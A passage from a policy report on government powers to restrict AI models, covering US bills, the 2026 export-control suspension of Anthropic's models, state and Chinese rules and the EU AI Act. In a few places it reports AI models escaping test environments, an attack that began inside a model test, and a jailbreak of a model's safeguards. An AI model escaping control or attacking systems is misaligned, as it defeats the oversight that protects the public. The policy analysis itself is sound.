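An order could apply to particular customers or purposes, so the Secretary could in principle bar a model from one sector and leave it on sale in the rest. But the grounds for an order are too narrow to cover most of the harms that worry hospitals. The deaths or injuries must come from a single incident, and the model must have helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in something like a cyberattack or a killing, or escaped control. A model that gave slightly wrong doses to hundreds of patients in different hospitals would probably not meet these conditions. The bill is narrower still for the armed forces. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the Secretary could not base an order on the danger of a lawful military use.

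Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, including by distillation, unless the order said otherwise. It would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted together with the developer, but probably not an unconnected person running a downloaded copy. The computing threshold could also leave gaps, because officials could raise it by regulation but not lower it, while better algorithms will tend to let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less computing.

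Anthropic's draft would make blocking harder, since the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a judge. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge protects developers from political pressure, and Anthropic has a direct interest in this because in June the government had used an export-control directive to force it to suspend its most advanced models. Both Anthropic's draft and the House bill would limit the executive as well as give it a new power. The draft would bar any department other than Commerce from suspending a model, and the House bill would make its emergency orders the only federal means of restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

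Other members of Congress want to go further. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a gap in the bill, which covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, began inside a test of an unreleased model.

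Two proposals come closer to prior approval. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to ban models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

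### After the November elections

None of these bills had become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act still in committee in September. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. Her version would add audits and disclosure of work in which AI systems help build their successors, and would let stricter state laws stand. She published a summary on 19 November, but not the full text. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить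 слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that Obernolte hopes an AI bill from the summer will pass before January. That bill would establish a federal centre for AI standards with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

The Senate draft's prospects are less clear. Two of its three negotiators, John Thune and Ted Cruz, are Republicans who will lose their posts as majority leader and committee chair in January. The third, Amy Klobuchar, is a Democrat who wants developers to test their models with government experts. The negotiators had not decided who would run the tests.

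President Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI down, could veto a bill. If every member votes, overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Giving the government power to block models has some Republican support, but a full licensing system would have much less chance.

### State laws without licences

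California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but developers do not need its approval to release a model.

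The law requires a developer to follow its own plan, so a developer that has promised not to release a model above a certain level of danger would break the law by releasing one. But the developer writes the promise and may change it if it publishes its reasons. Such a law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its unconditional pledge to pause.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but did not require them to get approval first. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. Illinois has a related statute, SB 315. Rep. Trahan's office says the original FRONTIER Act targets the New York, California and Illinois laws in the clause that limits state rules on disclosure, outside audits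 and incident reports. The same clause leaves states free to regulate how hospitals and other deployers use AI, and to set terms for the AI they buy themselves.

The Trump administration has also tried to restrain the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a bill much like California's law was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

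Developers complain that 50 sets of rules would be costly. Safety groups reply that weak federal rules would prevent states from dealing with new dangers. In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Brad Carson, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the proposal a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

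### Registration in China

Since August 2023, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have required providers to register public AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The provider assesses its service and files the results with the local office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, and that office passes them to the national one. The Chinese term for this process means "filing", but it works much like a licence because a provider cannot normally open its service to the public until the regulator has accepted the file.

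A 2024 technical standard sets out the tests. The provider prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. Many of the risks concern political content, discrimination and privacy, but the list also includes inaccuracy in sensitive services such as medical information. A provider can therefore train its model to meet known criteria, which makes approval predictable, but the tests provide less information about dangers outside the list.

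By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services. Local offices had recorded another 105 applications that used accepted models and so went through a lighter procedure. The system evidently lets many services through, though the figures do not show how many applicants gave up or changed their models first.

The measures exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A hospital that gives a model only to its own doctors appears to be exempt, but one that opens a chatbot to patients may have to register it. *DeepSeek's "Low-Cost" Adoption Across China's Hospital Systems* (Zeng et al., 2025) reported that at least 300 Chinese hospitals had begun using DeepSeek's models within months of R1's release in January 2025.

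## Review and recall by the US executive in 2026

No US law in 2026 required developers to get approval before releasing a model, but the executive branch held back finished models. In early June President Trump set up a voluntary government review of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to block foreign users from its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide.

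### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 concerns models that are very good at hacking. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several departments 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a set of tests and design a voluntary framework for using them.

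The tests are classified benchmarks of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Outsiders cannot check where the threshold lies. A developer can ask whether a model still in development would qualify, and officials may share their assessments with the developer.

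Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The public gets the model only after both stages. If a developer used the full 30 days and then kept the model with its partners for 13 days, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon, the public would wait 43 days. That is well short of the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail, but a large part of the few months that separate the leading US companies.

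The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit. This disclaimer gives developers limited protection because it restricts only what officials can do under that section. Other clauses preserve departments' powers under existing laws and give nobody a right to sue over the order. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export law to restrict a model, and a developer could not rely on the order in court to stop it.

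*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. But *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing models under agreements with the major developers. The order added a classified threshold, a role for the NSA and a fixed period for review. Officials had still not published the procedures in late June, according to *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer. By the end of September, Google had announced Argon while taking part in a voluntary government process for early access.

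The order mentions hospitals only once, in a provision for the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Hospitals could thus get earlier access to a restricted model, as they did in the developers' own programmes.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on Tuesday 9 June. It had let the government test Fable 5 first, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Amazon researchers then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the report to the administration, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased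 Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

At 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, forbidding it to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence from his department. The ban extended to foreign nationals living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

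Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. US citizens therefore lost access, although the letter did not bar them from using the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the action as the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company's older models stayed available.

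| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Vetted partners in Project Glasswing |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 US institutions that the government had approved |
| From 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with others to follow in consultation with the government |

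Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which ended the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex and for their foreign employees. It also allowed Anthropic's foreign staff to use the model. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included major companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

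Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for its releases, and to report malicious activity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company agreed to give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and to notify them quickly of serious jailbreaks. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research.

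Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier wrongly flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so a hospital's software team, for instance, would get more refusals on work unrelated to hacking.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that his letter set no criteria for doing so and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal. The exact terms of the commitments are also secret, so customers cannot tell what would count as a breach.

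### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. According to Axios, officials also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem. Semafor reported that the government also thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to the model, and adds that Anthropic said officials had never raised this with it.

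These concerns call for different remedies. A better classifier can close a gap in Fable 5's safeguards, but it doesn't address the concern about a Mythos partner with Chinese connections. The approved list addressed that concern more directly, because officials could leave such a partner off it.

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) gives the case for acting first. On this view, export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if officials think foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access at once and argue about the technical merits afterwards. Officials can lift a wrongful suspension after customers have lost days or weeks of access, but they cannot undo an attack.

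Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It found that less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could also produce the results that had alarmed the government. It argued that recalling every model with a narrow weakness would stop new releases across the industry, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

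The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others reached it too. More than 80 security specialists, some from large firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

Hoefer traces the disagreement to two different reasons for restricting a model: it adds to what an adversary could already do, or it has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. On the first view, the suspension achieved little if a free Chinese model did equally well. The second view is easier to administer because officials need not survey every other model. They also don't have to wait for proof that might come only after the ability has spread. But nearly every leading model has some ability that officials could call sensitive, so this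 approach could justify almost any recall.

Acting late matters less with a hosted model because the developer can still switch it off. However, attackers would still know about any flaws they had found, and rivals would keep anything they had distilled from the model.

Anthropic did not object to a government power to block models. Two days after the recall, Amodei's essay from the same month was still available. It argued for such a power, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought that a letter without standards, based on disputed facts, was presumably not what Amodei had in mind. Critics of Anthropic's approach to regulation also disliked the order. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who feared that unexplained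 export controls would make companies delay new models, depriving the public of useful tools.

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether Commerce had applied the same standard to other models, including open-weight ones, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order. They also asked who could restore access and on what criteria. Two of the four, Obernolte and Lieu, later introduced bills that would give the government statutory power to stop models.

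### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Commerce sent its order as an "is-informed" letter, which confidentially notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department does not have to publish a rule first. It has used these letters fairly often to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific parties in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the method as familiar but the scope as unprecedented, because this letter covered every foreign national in the world.

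It could reach people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a French engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to France, even though the code has not left the country. The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents.

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

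Neither text settles whether a person who types a question into a hosted model and reads the reply has received an export. The user never sees the weights or the source code. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over a network is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress has also been considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought the department lacked that power.

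Commerce could answer that distillation makes access equivalent to a transfer, and Anthropic's complaints about Chinese developers support this argument. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it legally weak. Engineers can, with effort, work out a program's source code from its object code (the machine-readable version), yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. They also do not count merely potential access to technology as a release. Distillation differs from recovering source code because it can be done on a vast scale, but that is more a reason to change the regulations than to read them differently.

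Rozenshtein has also raised the possibility, which the Harvard essay discusses, that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop another controlled item. A reply containing the design of a restricted weapon component could qualify. This would avoid the question of access, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not say which controlled items their answers would help build.

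The order's breadth is a separate problem. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence users in listed countries, but the letter also excluded a Canadian lawyer. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably made a court ruling less urgent.

The government had few better laws to use. The Biden administration had written a rule to control exports of model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The Treasury already uses a law on economic emergencies to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but that law protects "informational materials", and a model's answers may count as such materials. Commerce's legal position was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, since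 access to weights probably is a release of technology, and weakest for the ordinary customers who made up most of those affected.

These doubts did not delay the shutdown. A company that ignored the letter while it went to court would have risked criminal penalties if it lost, and Anthropic chose to negotiate. HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may bring faster results than litigation. If other developers draw the same conclusion, Commerce can use the power repeatedly before any court rules on whether it has that power.

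No letter to a developer could have recalled Kimi K2.7, even if officials had thought that open-weight model equally dangerous.

### GPT-5.6 and the September accord

In the same month, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 without being ordered to. The administration had asked it to stagger the release, starting with a small group of organisations while officials examined security concerns. OpenAI released the model to that group on 26 June, the day Commerce approved the list for Mythos 5. Semafor described the group's members as government-approved, which would mean that officials were deciding on access customer by customer. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, and called the arrangement a "short-term step" towards wider release in the following weeks. According to Axios, OpenAI also said that such reviews were not sustainable.

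The request had no stated legal force, but OpenAI received it within two weeks of Commerce taking a rival's product off the market. HSF Kramer therefore doubts that the reviews are voluntary in practice, since a developer that declines one risks sudden export controls. The June order and the June letter thus worked together, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The treatment of OpenAI also weakens the suspicion, reported by Just Security, that officials had acted only because of Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Some suspicion remains because Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline rather than the request and preview that OpenAI got.

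For most customers, the request meant only a short delay before OpenAI released the model to the public.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Better audits might still affect deployment by giving a board reason to delay a model or giving officials evidence for another export order.

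### Whether such a power could be aimed at one sector

Commerce sorted users first by nationality and then by the name of their organisation, regardless of what they used the models for. House members listed health care and national defence in their letter among the sectors that increasingly use such systems. A hospital and a weapons manufacturer that both relied on Fable 5 would have lost it on the same evening. Anthropic's usage policy already barred the manufacturer from designing weapons with the model, but the manufacturer would also have lost it for payroll and correspondence. Both organisations could go back to an older Claude model, so the loss would have been serious mainly for organisations whose products depended on the newest one.

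Export law allows narrower orders. Section 744.22 covers a type of user and a type of use, and earlier is-informed letters named specific foreign parties. Commerce could require a licence before a named foreign arms maker used a model, or before anyone supplied it to a foreign military intelligence service. A court would probably accept such an order more readily than a worldwide ban, though the doubt about hosted access would remain. An order against foreign hospitals would be much harder to justify, because the danger that a model gives patients bad advice has little to do with US national security.

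Inside the United States, the power covers only foreign nationals, so it cannot by itself stop an American hospital from giving a model to American doctors. American doctors lost access to Fable 5 in June only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign nationals. According to HSF Kramer, the company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If it can check these reliably, then under a second order an American doctor could keep using the model while a colleague on the same ward with a temporary visa could not.

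A ban on one sector would also fail wherever the developer cannot tell which sector a customer works in. A list of approved organisations avoids this problem because the developer can refuse everyone not on it. But a government that used such a list to keep a model from arms makers would also keep it from every hospital it had not yet approved.

The executive has little reason to use this power against its own armed forces. Government agencies were among the first to get Mythos 5 back, and HSF Kramer describes a wider policy of securing unrestricted use for the US government while limiting access abroad. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. A foreign health ministry with the same frustration might prefer a model whose weights it could keep on its own machines. To keep AI out of American hospitals, officials would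 need powers over medical products or medical practice, which export law does not give them.

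## Rules that attach to the use: the EU AI Act and sector regulators elsewhere

A government can also leave a general-purpose model on the market and regulate how people use it. A hospital must then meet strict conditions before using the model to rank emergency patients, while an office that uses the same model to write letters faces hardly any. The leading example is the European Union's AI Act, although it also sets some rules for the models themselves.

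Unlike a developer's refusal, rules on uses, such as those for patient-triage software, still apply when a hospital switches to another model. But someone has to notice each use, and there are far more hospitals and software firms to monitor than leading developers.

### Forbidden and high-risk uses

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned practices including social scoring, manipulative techniques, the untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). None of the bans prohibits AI across a whole sector. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

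Most of the Act's restraint comes from its rules on a second category, "high-risk" systems, which firms may sell if they meet certain duties. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by EU safety law, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex I lists the relevant laws, including those on medical devices, lifts and toys. A system is also high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. The version of Annex III on artificialintelligenceact.eu also includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", which help decide who needs treatment first.

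Small differences in purpose can change whether the Act treats software as high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of software that a public authority uses to invite people to preventive screening, such as mammograms. The software is high-risk if it also judges whether each person is eligible, a use listed in Annex III. If it only finds people who need preventive care, that entry does not cover it, as long as nobody uses its output to set priorities. Annex III has no entry for discharge summaries, so a tool that writes them is high-risk only if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

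The Act calls the firm that puts a system on the market the "provider". The provider of a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, use suitable data, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The provider must also make sure the system is accurate and secure enough, monitor it after sale, and report serious incidents. The deployer (here the hospital) must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent staff to oversee the system. A firm that sells a triage tool can check its own compliance, whereas most medical devices need a certificate from an outside assessor. The high-risk label therefore makes deployment slower and more expensive but does not forbid it.

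### One model in four uses

The table follows one model through four uses.

| Use | Rules under the Act | Who bears them | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Tell users that they are dealing with AI; mark generated content | The developer, as provider of the chatbot | 2 August 2026, with four more months for older systems to add the marking |
| Tool that sorts emergency patients | High-risk duties under Annex III | The firm that sells the tool, and the hospital as deployer | 2 December 2027 |
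| Part of a medical device | High-risk duties under Annex I, on top of device law | The device manufacturer, and the hospital as deployer | 2 August 2028; device law already applies |
| Military targeting aid | None | Nobody | Not applicable |

The chatbot provider's duties are light. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* notes that the provider need not tell users they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. Software must be able to detect and read the marks on generated content.

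Some triage tools are also medical devices. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a Commission draft under which these tools count as high-risk through Annex I instead of Annex III. They would then presumably get the later compliance date, which gives their manufacturers eight more months than the makers of triage tools that are not medical devices.

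Nils Lölfing, a lawyer whom Eglovitch interviewed, puts the threshold for devices at roughly Class IIa, the EU device-law category for products of moderate risk. Simple Class I devices, which manufacturers certify themselves, fall below it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the Commission until August 2027 to specify which AI duties it can relax because device law already provides equal protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would handle AI within ordinary device approval. American device law also depends heavily on the purpose the manufacturer states for the device.

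Article 2(3) exempts the targeting aid from the Act. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as their sale or use is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies whether a ministry or a private contractor runs the system, and whether or not anyone has modified it. A firm that sold the same image-analysis software to an army and a police force would presumably have to comply only for the police sale. The developer still has duties for the underlying model, because it also sells that model for civilian work.

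artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives the legislators' reasons. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and public international law already governs defence. These are reasons about who has authority, and they do not imply that military uses are safe. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in separate international talks.

It is also difficult in practice to separate national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it covers, as Verfassungsblog points out. For example, an intelligence service and a police counter-terrorism unit might use the same model to search the same messages for the same plot.

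### Who is responsible when the purpose changes

A developer cannot foresee every product that other firms will build on its model. *Article 25* of the EU AI Act therefore makes anyone who changes a system's intended purpose to a high-risk one the provider of that system. If a software firm connects a general assistant to an emergency department's records and sells it as a triage tool, it has changed the intended purpose. The firm then takes on all the provider's duties for high-risk systems, and the developer stops being the provider of that system.

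This puts responsibility on the firm that knows the use, but that firm may know little about the model. The developer must therefore give it technical documentation, describe the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and provide access for testing. A developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The software firm is then responsible for the accuracy of a model it may not be able to examine.

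A separate paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and access it needs. It exempts most free and open-source components, but not general-purpose models. It is unclear how a small firm that has downloaded a model's weights would get the model's developer to sign such an agreement.

The main weakness of these rules is that they rely on the supplier's own statement of intended purpose. A company can avoid the high-risk duties by stating that its chatbot is not for triage, even if doctors regularly ask it which patient to see first.

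The European Commission tried to narrow this gap in May 2026 with its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the draft, a supplier that presents its system as suitable for almost anything, and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, would be treated as intending those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks it may be hard to rebut.

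But the guidelines are a draft, and even the final version would not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also close only part of the gap. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026) notes that misuse does not become part of the intended purpose merely because the supplier could foresee it. A supplier that clearly excludes triage in all its documents could therefore avoid the duties, even if many doctors ignore the exclusion.

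The draft may also reward the wrong kind of usage policy. Anthropic's policy permits triage recommendations if a qualified person reviews them, which makes it harder to argue that triage is outside the system's purpose. Google's terms for software firms that use Gemini prohibit any use in clinical practice. A developer that sets sensible conditions could have more legal duties than one that bans the use and does little to enforce the ban.

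If the duties don't apply to the chatbot's supplier, they may fall on the hospital. A hospital that formally adopts a general chatbot for triage has probably changed the chatbot's purpose and become its provider, although it has few means of testing the model. If a single doctor uses the chatbot for triage without telling anyone, probably nobody will carry out an assessment or tell a regulator.

One EU rule does not depend on a system's stated purpose. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to a general-purpose system if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the Commission's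 AI Office share enforcement.

Legislators could write a similar rule for triage, requiring chatbot providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable use in emergency departments. It would be much harder to follow, because software can often recognise a sexual image but can seldom tell whether a medical question concerns a real patient.

### Duties on the model and the Commission's powers

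The Act also regulates general-purpose models themselves, whatever people use them for. Since August 2025 developers have had to keep technical documentation, tell firms that build on their models what the models can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material. Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists these duties, which include adversarial testing, reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against cyberattack. Some open-source models are exempt from part of the paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk.

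The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. At Anthropic's July rate of revenue, 3 per cent would be nearly $2 billion. The Act lets developers release a model without the Commission's prior approval, so these powers are closer to the American proposals for blocking models than to a licence.

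By early December the Commission appeared to have used only its mildest power, the request for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Commission sent one set of requests to developers of advanced models, about security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and the other to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training material.

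On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the companies had reported incidents but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. A formal investigation was possible, but she did not announce one.

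Virkkunen has also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The Commission has not yet shown that it would enforce this view against a developer that disagreed. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, so the lack of fines or restrictions is weak evidence of whether the powers will work.

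These powers are also poorly suited to keeping a model out of one sector. The extra duties concern large-scale risks, and restricting the model would probably affect hospitals, banks and offices together, much as the American export order did in June. If a model often left medicines out of discharge summaries, whoever supervises the hospital's software would be responsible for dealing with it. The July amendment made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a developer builds on its own model, but it left medical devices and other firms' products to national authorities.

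### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have applied.

The European Union justified the delay on the grounds that the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. The Act sets broad requirements, such as adequate accuracy, and leaves the detail to those standards. Without them, a firm that made a triage tool in August 2026 would have had to guess how accurate the tool needed to be. It might then have had to repeat its tests once the standards appeared, an expense that small firms could least afford.

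The legislators also said that they were not reducing the level of protection. That is hard to accept for the period of the delay, when none of these duties will apply to the triage tools that patients encounter. The harm is smaller for medical devices, because device law already requires an assessment, and greater for tools that no other product law covers.

The delay will have some effects even after it ends. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers later copies of the same type and model. A firm that first sells a triage tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged to new hospitals for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but a private hospital's tool would have no deadline.

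If replacing the model inside a tool counts as a significant change, most exemptions for tools built on general-purpose AI will soon lapse. Otherwise, a firm could replace the most important part of its product and remain exempt. Either way, the delay gives firms a reason to get products onto the market before the deadline.

The Legal 500 advises companies not to expect another extension, because the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready. However, the old dates were also fixed before they were extended.

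### Twenty jurisdictions without a leading developer

Most governments cannot license the companies that build the leading models, because those companies are in the United States or China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what such governments do instead. The paper includes the EU in its sample and defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that has no leading developer but has influence over how people use the models.

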